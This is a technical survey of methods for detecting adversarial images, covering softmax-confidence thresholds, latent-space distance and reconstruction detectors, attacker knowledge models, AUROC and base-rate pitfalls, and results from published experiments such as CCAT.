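# Detecting adversarial inputs by softmax confidence and by distance or reconstruction error in latent space

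## The detection task and how detectors are scored

A small, well-chosen change to an image can make a neural network assign it to the wrong class, even though a person sees no difference. The changed image is called an adversarial input. Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label such inputs correctly. Most of those attempts failed, and many researchers then turned to the more modest aim of detecting adversarial inputs and refusing to classify them. Some detectors reject any input on which the classifier's own confidence is low. Others measure how far the input's representation inside the network lies from those of the training data, or how well a second model can reconstruct the input from a compressed code.

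The usual example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the addition of a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To make the noise, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the network's training cost J with respect to each pixel, which gives the direction in which a change to that pixel raises the cost, and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

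η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters and η the perturbation. This is the fast gradient sign method, which recurs throughout the literature. For the panda, ε was .007, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that an 8-bit PNG file could not store this change. This attacker must therefore feed numbers directly into the network.

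The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a chosen norm, which is a rule for measuring size. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the common choices: ℓ0 counts the changed pixels, ℓ2 is Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.55. Shifting just one number by 0.55 gives the same ℓ2 size but an ℓ∞ size 55 times as large. Some experiments fix a budget and count how often the attack succeeds, while others, including Carlini and Wagner's, search for the nearest adversarial input and report its distance.

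Let C(x) be the class that the network assigns to an input x. Suppose x is natural, meaning that nobody has tampered with it, and the network classifies it correctly. A nearby input x′ is then adversarial if C(x′) ≠ C(x). The attack is targeted if the attacker also chooses which wrong class the network should assign.

A defender can respond to x′ in two ways. A robust classifier would still output "panda", while a classifier with a detector may reject the input and output no label. Detection looks easier because the detector need not know what the image shows, but it can also wrongly reject clean inputs. A detector that rejects everything catches every attack and is useless, so any claim about caught attacks also needs a figure for clean inputs wrongly rejected.

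### Where each detector takes its reading

The networks in question are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix, adds a vector and, in the most common design, sets negative results to zero. The numbers that come out of the intermediate layers are the hidden activations, or features, and the space of all possible activations is the latent space. (The codes of an autoencoder, described below, form a latent space too.) The final layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

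pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network outputs the first class with a softmax confidence of 0.67.

A small change to the input can cause a large change in the output probability. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a toy network with two layers and a single output, where a sigmoid function converts the raw score to a probability, as softmax does for multiple classes. A small perturbation of the inputs raises the raw score from −1 to 1.5 and the output probability from 0.2689 to 0.8176.

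Softmax-confidence detectors use the classifier's final output. They compare one score with a fixed threshold and reject the input if the score falls on the wrong side. In the panda example, any minimum confidence high enough to reject the gibbon answer at 99.3% also rejects the correct panda answer at 57.7%, though one image doesn't show how these detectors perform on average.

Distance and density detectors use activations from earlier in the network, in the hidden layers, where there is some reason to expect adversarial inputs to look different. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an expert traced a normal panda image and an adversarial one through the same network. Their paths began to diverge at a particular hidden layer, where neurons that responded to the boundary between black and white fur in the normal image stayed inactive for the adversarial one.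 The expert thought this was why the network later failed to detect the panda's ear. This is one person's interpretation of one pair of images, but it illustrates the kind of difference a latent-space detector would have to pick up.

Reconstruction detectors run an autoencoder alongside the classifier. The autoencoder compresses the input into a short code and then rebuilds it, and the detector's score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version. The families of detectors sometimes overlap. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attached a decoder to a classifier of handwritten digits and also fed it the classifier's logits, so their reconstruction error depends partly on the classifier's output. They also tested a detector that uses only pixel statistics and no network.

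### Support, and what stands in for it

Distance, density and reconstruction detectors assume that a network's answers can be trusted only where it had data to learn from. Probability theory calls this region the support of the data distribution, the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. Equivalently, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it has positive probability.

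No detector computes the support of the image distribution, and knowing it would be of little use. If the distribution consisted only of the finite set of training images, its support would be exactly those images, and every new photograph would fall outside it. The true support, by contrast, is too large. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so even a value forty standard deviations from the mean is in its support. If natural images contain any noise of this kind, no input lies outside their support.

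Statisticians therefore settle for estimating something looser than the exact support. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) look for a "simple" region such that a new point from the distribution falls outside it with probability at most ν, a value set in advance. The method leaves out a small part of the distribution in return for a region that can be estimated from finite data. Choosing ν also, in effect, sets how many clean inputs to reject.

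Support measure will serve as the umbrella term for any score of how well training data cover an input's position. Each kind leans on a further assumption:

- Distance to nearby training points needs a metric that matches what people care about. Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that network features supply one, because two images that look identical can land among the features of entirely different classes.
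- Density requires a model of how the features are distributed, and a poor fit will give high density to empty regions or low density to populated ones.
- Reconstruction error measures what an autoencoder has learned to rebuild. It may rebuild some images that resemble nothing in the training data, and fail on a rare but genuine one.

A detector that measures support in latent space can miss an unnatural image even if its measure is exact. A network computes a continuous function, so an input inside the support of the natural data always has features inside the support of the natural features. An input whose features fall outside that support must therefore be outside the support of the natural data. But many different images share the same features, so an unnatural image can have features in the middle of a well-populated region belonging to the wrong class.

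### Mistakes, strangers and attacks

Classifiers make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. The network that Carlini and Wagner used on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, labels 91.5% of clean test images correctly. The remaining 8.5% are natural errors, which are ordinary images from the same source as the training data that the network misclassifies. There is no particular reason to expect a support measure to flag them, since they may lie well within the training data. Softmax confidence might flag them, and Hendrycks and Gimpel originally proposed it as a baseline for detecting natural errors and unfamiliar inputs.

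Unfamiliar inputs are a separate case. If a classifier trained only on animals is shown a photograph of a bicycle, none of its labels is correct, even if nobody has tampered with the photograph. The extreme case is an image that belongs to no class at all, which KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* calls a rubbish class example. An attacker may also make such images, but not by slightly changing a correctly labelled one.

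Success on one kind of input does not carry over to the others. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) tested this directly on classifiers trained partly on adversarial inputs to make them resist small perturbations. The test started from random noise instead of a real image and adjusted the noise step by step to raise the probability of a chosen class. The classifiers assigned unrecognisable noise to familiar classes with close to 100% confidence. Training against small changes to real images evidently did little to prevent confident errors on images far from any real one.

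The distinction also affects scoring. Rejecting a natural error is often right, but it counts as a false alarm in experiments where the detector is supposed to accept every clean image.

### What the attacker knows

A detector's results depend heavily on whether the attacker was trying to evade it. Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work by Biggio and others, distinguish three types of attacker.

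The zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know that a detector exists. To simulate this attacker, the experimenter runs a strong, fixed attack on the classifier alone, then passes the resulting inputs to the detector.

The limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection scheme the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector's parameters or the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, builds inputs that defeat it, and relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one network to fool another.

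A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the classifier and the detector, including the detector's parameters, and searches for an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector does not flag. An attack designed to evade the detector is called an adaptive attack, whether or not the attacker knows the detector's parameters.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks using the more familiar labels "white-box" and "black-box". These labels do not correspond exactly to this scheme, because an attacker can have white-box access to the classifier and still know nothing about the detector.

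The three tests are progressively harder for a detector to pass. If a fixed attack gets past the detector, the detector has failed and the harder tests are unnecessary. If no attacker with perfect knowledge can succeed, no attacker with less knowledge can either, but an experiment can only try particular attacks, so it cannot show that all of them would fail. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious formula for the attacker's objective often made a detector look much stronger than it was, and that a better formula then broke it. A successful adaptive attack therefore refutes a detector's claim to security, while a failed one may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong objective.

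### Rates, thresholds and rare attacks

Detectors report a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Two rates then describe the result:

- The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake.

Flagging inputs more readily raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, so neither means much alone. Carlini and Wagner retrained two neural-network detectors on adversarial examples and found that on CIFAR-10 a 70% true-positive rate came with a 40% false-positive rate, even though the attack was fixed and did not adapt to the detectors.

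The false-positive rate depends only on the clean data and the threshold, so an attacker cannot change it. The true-positive rate depends on both the detector and the attack, and it can fall sharply when the attack changes.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that it equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious, three clean images score 1, 2 and 4, and two adversarial images score 3 and 5. The adversarial image scores higher in five of the six clean-adversarial pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

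Hendrycks and Gimpel add a warning that the AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other. Attacks usually are rare, or at least a defender would hope so. Take a million inputs, 1 in 1,000 of them attacked, and a detector with a 95% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
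| All inputs | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,900 flagged inputs, 950 are attacks, so the detector's precision is under 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and clean inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 95%.

Balanced test sets are still used. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, sets its threshold on clean images alone, with a target false-positive rate of 2%, and then reports precision on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Fixing the false-positive rate in advance makes comparisons between methods fair, but the precision figures apply only when half the images are attacks. If 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with a 2% false-positive rate would raise about 20,000 false alarms per million inputs, and fewer than 5%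 of its flags would be correct even if it caught every attack. For half the flags to be correct, a detector that catches 95% of attacks would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

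## Why a wrong answer can carry high softmax confidence: the mathematics

A softmax-confidence detector works only if adversarial inputs tend to receive lower confidence than clean ones. Nothing in the softmax formula ensures this. Let k be the predicted class. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(zₖ) gives

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(−(zₖ − zⱼ)))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. For example, logits of (5, 3, 1), (105, 103, 101) and (−95, −97, −99) all give the first class a confidence of 0.87. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses this property in one of its proofs.

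This would be true even of a perfect classifier. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, note that softmax, with the usual training loss, turns a network's outputs into an estimate of the probability of each class given the image. Bayes' rule writes that probability as

P(k | x) = p(x | k) P(k) / Σⱼ p(x | j) P(j)

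where p(x | k) is the density of class-k images at x. Suppose pandas and gibbons are the only classes and equally common, and the panda density at x is 100 times the gibbon density. The probability of "panda" is then 0.99. It is 0.99 for a typical panda photograph, and it is still 0.99 if both densities are a billion times lower because x looks like no photograph at all. The overall density cancels, and that density is what a support measure tries to capture.

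### How small changes to many pixels add up

The missing information would matter less if a small perturbation could move the logits only slightly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues explain why it can move them a long way, using a linear model. Let a be the correct class and b the wrong class that the attacker wants. In a linear model the difference between their logits is

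zₐ − z_b = v · x + c

where v is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and c the difference between their constant terms. The attacker adds a perturbation η whose entries may each be at most ε in size, which changes the logit difference by v · η = Σᵢ vᵢηᵢ. No term in this sum can fall below −ε|vᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that value in every term at once by setting ηᵢ = −ε · sign(vᵢ). The largest possible reduction is therefore

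ε Σᵢ |vᵢ| = ε‖v‖₁

The ℓ1 norm of v, written ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It equals the number of inputs times the mean absolute weight difference, so it grows with the size of the image while ε stays the same.

For a colour image with 3,072 input values between 0 and 1, an illustrative mean absolute weight difference of 0.05, and ε = 8/255, a perturbation can change the logit difference by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. The maximum is slightly lower if some pixels are too close to black or white to change by the full ε. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight difference has size 0.05 and the signs of the noise are random, the typical change is about 0.09. A classifier can therefore remain accurate under random noise but misclassify an image after an adversarial perturbation no larger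 than that noise.

Suppose the clean image has logits (5, 3, 1), with the first class correct. One attacker uses the whole budget to lower the first logit by 2.41 and raise the second by 2.41. Another stops just past the boundary between the first two classes.

| Input | Logits | Assigned class | Softmax confidence | Detector with threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Clean image | (5, 3, 1) | first (correct) | 0.87 | accepts |
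| Attack with full budget | (2.59, 5.41, 1) | second (wrong) | 0.93 | accepts |
| Attack stopping at the boundary | (3.99, 4.01, 1) | second (wrong) | 0.49 | rejects |

No other threshold would accept the clean image and reject the full-budget attack. At 0.9, the detector would reject the clean image and still accept the attack. The attacker needs a budget of about 3.3/255 to change the label and about 5.8/255 to get the wrong label past a threshold of 0.8. Softmax confidence catches only attackers who stop between those two budgets, by choice or because they reach their limit.

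The example holds the third logit fixed, which makes the attack look a little easier than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class. If the full-budget attack also pushed the third logit up to 5, confidence in the wrong label would be only 0.58. So the linear argument proves that confident errors are possible, but how often they occur depends on the weights.

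A wide lead for the correct class on the clean image does not settle the matter either. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that for any classifier a change of label requires

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

where γ is the gap between the two largest clean logits and Δ the vector of changes in the logits. In the boundary attack above, γ is 2 and the right-hand side is 2.02, so the inequality is almost exact. A large γ therefore protects an image only if something also limits how fast the logits can move, and its value at the clean image places no such limit. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, show that for any gap and any rate of change one can construct a classifier with a larger gap at some point and a faster rate of change around it.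 Their theorem concerns what can exist, so it leaves open how common such points are in trained networks.

### Trained networks, and what the attacker aims for

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with ε = 0.25.

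Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for this mechanism to apply, because designers make training easier by choosing components that behave almost linearly. With the same ε on all ten digits, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images at an average confidence of 97.6%. A shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% at an average confidence of 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong labels. The ε for the digits is about eight times the 8/255 in the worked example, so these results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the confidence to expect under a tight budget.

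Kalita and Singh attacked classifiers at a much smaller budget, 2/255, using projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the result within the budget. Softmax confidence separated clean from attacked inputs with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance. One would expect this if attacked inputs often received higher confidence than clean ones, as in the table.

The confidence of a wrong answer depends partly on the attacker's objective. The fast gradient sign method always uses the largest perturbation allowed, whereas a search for the nearest adversarial input tends to end close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, K, for how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the next highest. With ten classes, a lead of K guarantees a confidence of at least 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᴷ), which is 0.94 for K = 5. An attacker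 who expects a confidence threshold can raise K, but this requires a larger perturbation.

Some attacks produce low confidence by design. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) raised the logits of two wrong classes together. As the attack went on, the perturbed images fooled a second network more and more often, while confidence on the original network stayed near 0.6. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that softmax makes a strong attack look weak, which is a problem for anyone using confidence to grade attacks but would help a detector that rejects low-confidence inputs. They also state a lemma that raising the largest logit does not raise confidence if another class's logit rises by more. This holds when those two classes have nearly all the probability, but it can fail otherwise. For example, changing the logits from (2, 0, 1.9) to (3, 1.1, 1.9)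 raises confidence from 0.49 to 0.67, even though the second logit rises by more than the first.

### Confidence far from the training data

A large logit difference can also come from a gentle slope over a long distance. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction for ReLU networks, a common design that sets negative values to zero between layers.

Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Pick an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back. With only finitely many regions available, it must eventually enter one and stay there for good. In that last region, the difference between the logits of classes k and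 j is

α (vₖ − vⱼ) · x + constant

with vₖ and vⱼ the weight vectors that apply there. If one class has the largest value of vₖ · x, its lead over every other class grows without limit and its softmax confidence approaches 1. With two classes, a lead of 2 means a confidence of 0.88, a lead of 4 means 0.98 and a lead of 8 means 0.9997.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weight vectors within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold for a normally trained network. It also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on generalisation beyond the training data, warns that the theorem is about ReLU and that people often overstate its scope. If the last hidden layer can output only values in a fixed range, the logits are bounded and confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1, though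 the bound may be high enough to make little practical difference.

Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way, because their confidence already depends on distance from the training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink as the input moves away from a training point. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that the probability of each of the K classes then approaches 1/K.

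Hein and colleagues also tried the scaling on trained ReLU networks. They multiplied random noise images by α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. Moving those values back into range still left the networks more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

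The theorem doesn't explain the panda example, because it concerns inputs moved arbitrarily far away, while an adversarial input must stay within ε of a real image. If an image's brightest pixel has the value 0.5, ε = 8/255 allows the image to be scaled by a factor of at most about 1.06. Hein and colleagues call adversarial inputs a "related but different problem". High confidence in a wrong class near a real image requires a steep change in the logits, which the ℓ1 argument explains, whereas almost any slope is enough far away. The theorem does show that softmax confidence is not a general measure of distance from the training data.

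### Calibration on clean data

Calibrating a classifier on clean images need not make its confidence reliable on adversarial inputs. A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs it labels with confidence t, a fraction t are labelled correctly. For example, of 1,000 clean images labelled with confidence 0.93, about 930 should be labelled correctly. Calibration is an average over a distribution of images, and an attacker picks inputs that the distribution may almost never produce. The classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on clean images and wrong on every adversarial input that it labels with confidence 0.93.

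*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an attacker can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy using only perturbations that leave the predicted label, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, an attack with a budget of 2/255 raised a standard network's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.70% to 47.23%. Another attack with the same budget reduced it to 1.06%, so good calibration does not show that the inputs are unaltered. For a network trained on adversarial inputs, the most damaging attack at that budget raised calibration error only from 9.03% to 13.54%.

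The most common way of calibrating a network is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before softmax. It cannot undo the ReLU result, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after division by T. With two classes, it cannot change the ranking of inputs by confidence, so a detector with a suitably adjusted threshold would make the same decisions. With more classes, the ranking can change. For example, logits of (2, 0, 0) give higher confidence than (2, 1, −10) at T = 1 (0.79 against 0.73) but lower confidence at T = 2 (0.58 against 0.62). In the worked example, the full-budget attack still has higher confidence than the clean image at T = 2 (0.74 against 0.67).

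A guarantee under attack has to include a term for the attack. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the calibration error of medical image classifiers by a sum:

error under attack ≤ clean calibration error + sampling term + L · R

The bound includes the clean error, a sampling term and L · R, where R is the ℓ2 budget and L is an estimate of how fast confidence changes with the input. Calibrating on clean data reduces only the clean error and leaves L · R unchanged. The bound is optimistic because the sampling term covers chance variation in measured accuracy but not the accuracy lost when an attack changes labels. In tests on data like the training data, with R = 0.1, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the confidence bands.

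Thresholds set on clean data have the same weakness. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) analyses a system that monitors network traffic and outputs a set of candidate labels, using a cut-off chosen to include the true label at a fixed rate. If an attack shifts the scores, that rate can fall to zero. Calibrating a softmax-confidence detector on clean data likewise does not guarantee any true-positive rate.

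### When confidence rounds to 1

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so some of the changes an attack makes to the logits don't show up in the softmax confidence. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the top probability as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the largest logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others. Standard software computes the denominator by adding e⁻ᵐ to 1, and the sum rounds to 1 when e⁻ᵐ is small enough. In the usual 32-bit format, the computed probability is therefore exactly 1 when m exceeds about 16.6. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, this happens at about 5.5, where the true probability is 0.996.

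Ozbulak and colleagues show how much information about the size of the logits softmax can discard. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled it "radio", and then continued the attack. Three versions of the image had top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, yet the reported confidence was 1 for all three. The highest logit for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52. The attack required valid pixel values but did not limit the size of the perturbation, so an attacker who must keep the perturbation small might reach only much lower logits.

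In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) followed 1,000 adversarial inputs through 100 steps of two attacks. Average confidence jumped to almost 100% within a few steps, while the logits continued to rise. A detector that rejects low-confidence inputs would accept an input at 0.9999 as readily as one at 1, so rounding does not cause it to fail. But rounding does hide implausibly large logits, which Ozbulak and colleagues then used to detect adversarial inputs by thresholding the logits directly.

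The probabilities of the other classes retain some of this information. Floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1, so in 32-bit arithmetic these small probabilities keep shrinking until m reaches about 88, well beyond the value at which the top probability rounds to 1.

Rounding can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, find that rounding and underflow distort the gradients that attacks follow, so an attack may fail for numerical reasons.

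## Experiments that threshold softmax confidence

Researchers first tested softmax confidence on non-adversarial inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using it to detect test examples that a classifier gets wrong and out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel covered adversarial inputs in a separate paper.

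The baseline did well on both tasks. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. On text, the AUROC was 82% for judging whether film reviews were positive and 96% for tagging parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal. On unfamiliar inputs, the baseline separated a CIFAR-10 classifier's test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and a digit classifier's digits from printed letters with 85%. The lowest AUROC was 61%, for a tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs, which resemble newspaper text fairly closely.

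These results depend on the ranking of the scores rather than their values, which were far too high. The CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 80% on the images it got wrong. The digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits scored even higher. The networks usually assigned lower confidence to their errors than to their correct answers, but an attacker can choose inputs that a network misclassifies with confidence as high as it assigns to correct answers.

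### Where the attack stops

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel applied the idea to adversarial CIFAR-10 images. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the softmax output p from the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K classes the same probability:

KL(p‖u) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(K pᵢ) = log K − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the classes. The score is zero when all classes have equal probability, and with ten classes it cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.30. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, an output with 99% on one class scores 2.22 and one with 50% on one class scores 0.51. In the baseline paper, this score and the maximum softmax probability gave closely correlated results.

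Hendrycks and Gimpel report that the KL score often separates clean images easily from adversarial ones when the attack stops at a probability of about 50% for the wrong class. They then ran a harder attack, which also had to keep the KL score within a band around the mean for clean images, with the band's width measured in standard deviations (σ) of the clean scores. They allowed this attack 1,000 steps.

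| Largest allowed distance from the clean mean | Mean ℓ2 distortion | Mean ℓ∞ distortion | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| σ | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| σ/2 | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| σ/4 | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that attackers can already bypass the detector, but only by making a worse image. The ℓ2 distortion grew by a factor of 2.5 to 6.6, while the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distortion) grew by only 25% to 89%. The detector would therefore hinder an attacker limited in ℓ2 distortion much more than one limited in ℓ∞ distortion.

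The figures do not change steadily as the band narrows. If the averages include only successful attacks, the hardest images may be missing from some rows. The failed attacks are also weak evidence that the detector works, since a better search might have succeeded on the same images.

The stopping rule matters so much because confidence in the wrong class keeps rising after the attack crosses the decision boundary. In a linear model with two classes, an attack that moves an image twice its distance to the boundary gives the wrong class the same confidence that the correct class had on the clean image. No threshold can then catch the attack without also rejecting the clean image, whereas an attack that stops just past the boundary is easy to catch. If attacks often go further still, the AUROC falls below 50%, as it did in Kalita and Singh's test. A detection rate for softmax confidence is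 therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports when the attack stopped.

Thresholding softmax confidence does little against attacks that continue past the decision boundary. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The network labelled 0.22% of the attacked images correctly. They then rejected low-confidence inputs, using a threshold that kept 95% of the correctly classified ones, and accuracy on the remaining images was 0.18%. On clean images, the same procedure raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.4%.

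### Upper thresholds on the logits

An attack that goes much further than it needs to can be easy to spot in another way. Softmax confidence saturates near 1, but the logits keep growing. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore set an upper limit on the largest logit, with a separate threshold T for each class:

T = Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of that class's logit over the training images that the network labels correctly. With k = 3, the rule flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any network tested. Ozbulak and colleagues then chose a k between 2.2 and 4.9 for each network so that the rule flagged no genuine images. They chose k using the test images as well as the training images, so the false-positive rate of zero may not hold for new images.

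To measure the benefit, they ran two attacks that pushed the logits as high as possible and calculated what share of the range from zero to the highest logit lay above the threshold. The share was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% on ImageNet. These percentages don't measure how many attacks are detected. If the threshold is 50 and the highest logit is 200, the share is 75%, even if every real attacker stops at 40 and goes undetected.

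The rule misses any adversarial input whose logits look ordinary. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rule can add a limit on the logits, and they propose it only as a first filter that takes little compute. Such a limit need not reduce the attack's confidence much. With ten classes, the softmax confidence reaches 99% when the largest logit exceeds each of the others by 6.8, whatever its size. Requiring both a minimum confidence and a maximum logit would still leave the attacker a range to aim for. Hendrycks and Gimpel's band was a two-sided limit of this kind, though on a different score, and most of their attacks stayed within it.

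### Training the network to be uncertain

A defender could reply that these networks never learned to be uncertain about adversarial inputs. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial inputs with their correct labels, provided some evidence for this. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) searched around each natural image for the adversarial input with the highest confidence. On adversarially trained networks, rejecting low-confidence inputs significantly reduced the attacker's success rate while keeping most natural images.

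Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, made low confidence an explicit goal of training. Ordinary adversarial training asks for full confidence in the correct class everywhere within the perturbation budget. Their method, CCAT, asks for less confidence as the perturbation grows. For each attacked training image it takes three steps:

1. It searches within the budget ε for the perturbation δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability.
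2. It computes a weight λ, which falls from 1 at the clean image to 0 at the edge of the budget: λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.
3. It trains the network to output a mixture of the correct label and the uniform distribution: ỹ = λ · onehot(y) + (1 − λ)/K.

Here onehot(y) puts all the probability on the true class y. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σₖ ỹₖ log fₖ(x + δ), where fₖ is the network's probability for class k. Half of each training batch is attacked images, and half is clean images with their ordinary labels. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target probability of the correct class drop quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, it is 0.64 when the perturbation is 5% of the budget, 0.41 at 10%, and 0.10, the same as for every other class, by 50%.

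Stutz and colleagues expected the network to stay uncertain beyond the budget too, because training does not reward confidence there. They also proved that CCAT has an advantage in a simple case with two inputs of different classes exactly ε apart. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the network toward both labels at both points, so even the best classifier gets the rarer input wrong. CCAT favors no label at distance ε, so the network can classify both inputs correctly.

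Stutz and colleagues aimed their attacks at the detector. Most of the attacks maximised confidence in a wrong class, and for each test image the evaluation kept the most confident adversarial input any attack found. They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The error rate below is the number of images for which an attack produced an accepted wrong answer, divided by the number for which any version of the image within the budget was accepted. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

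| Training | MNIST, ℓ∞ = 0.3 | SVHN, ℓ∞ = 0.03 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.03 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.06 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, half clean images | 1.7% | 56.0% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CCAT | 7.4% | 39.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

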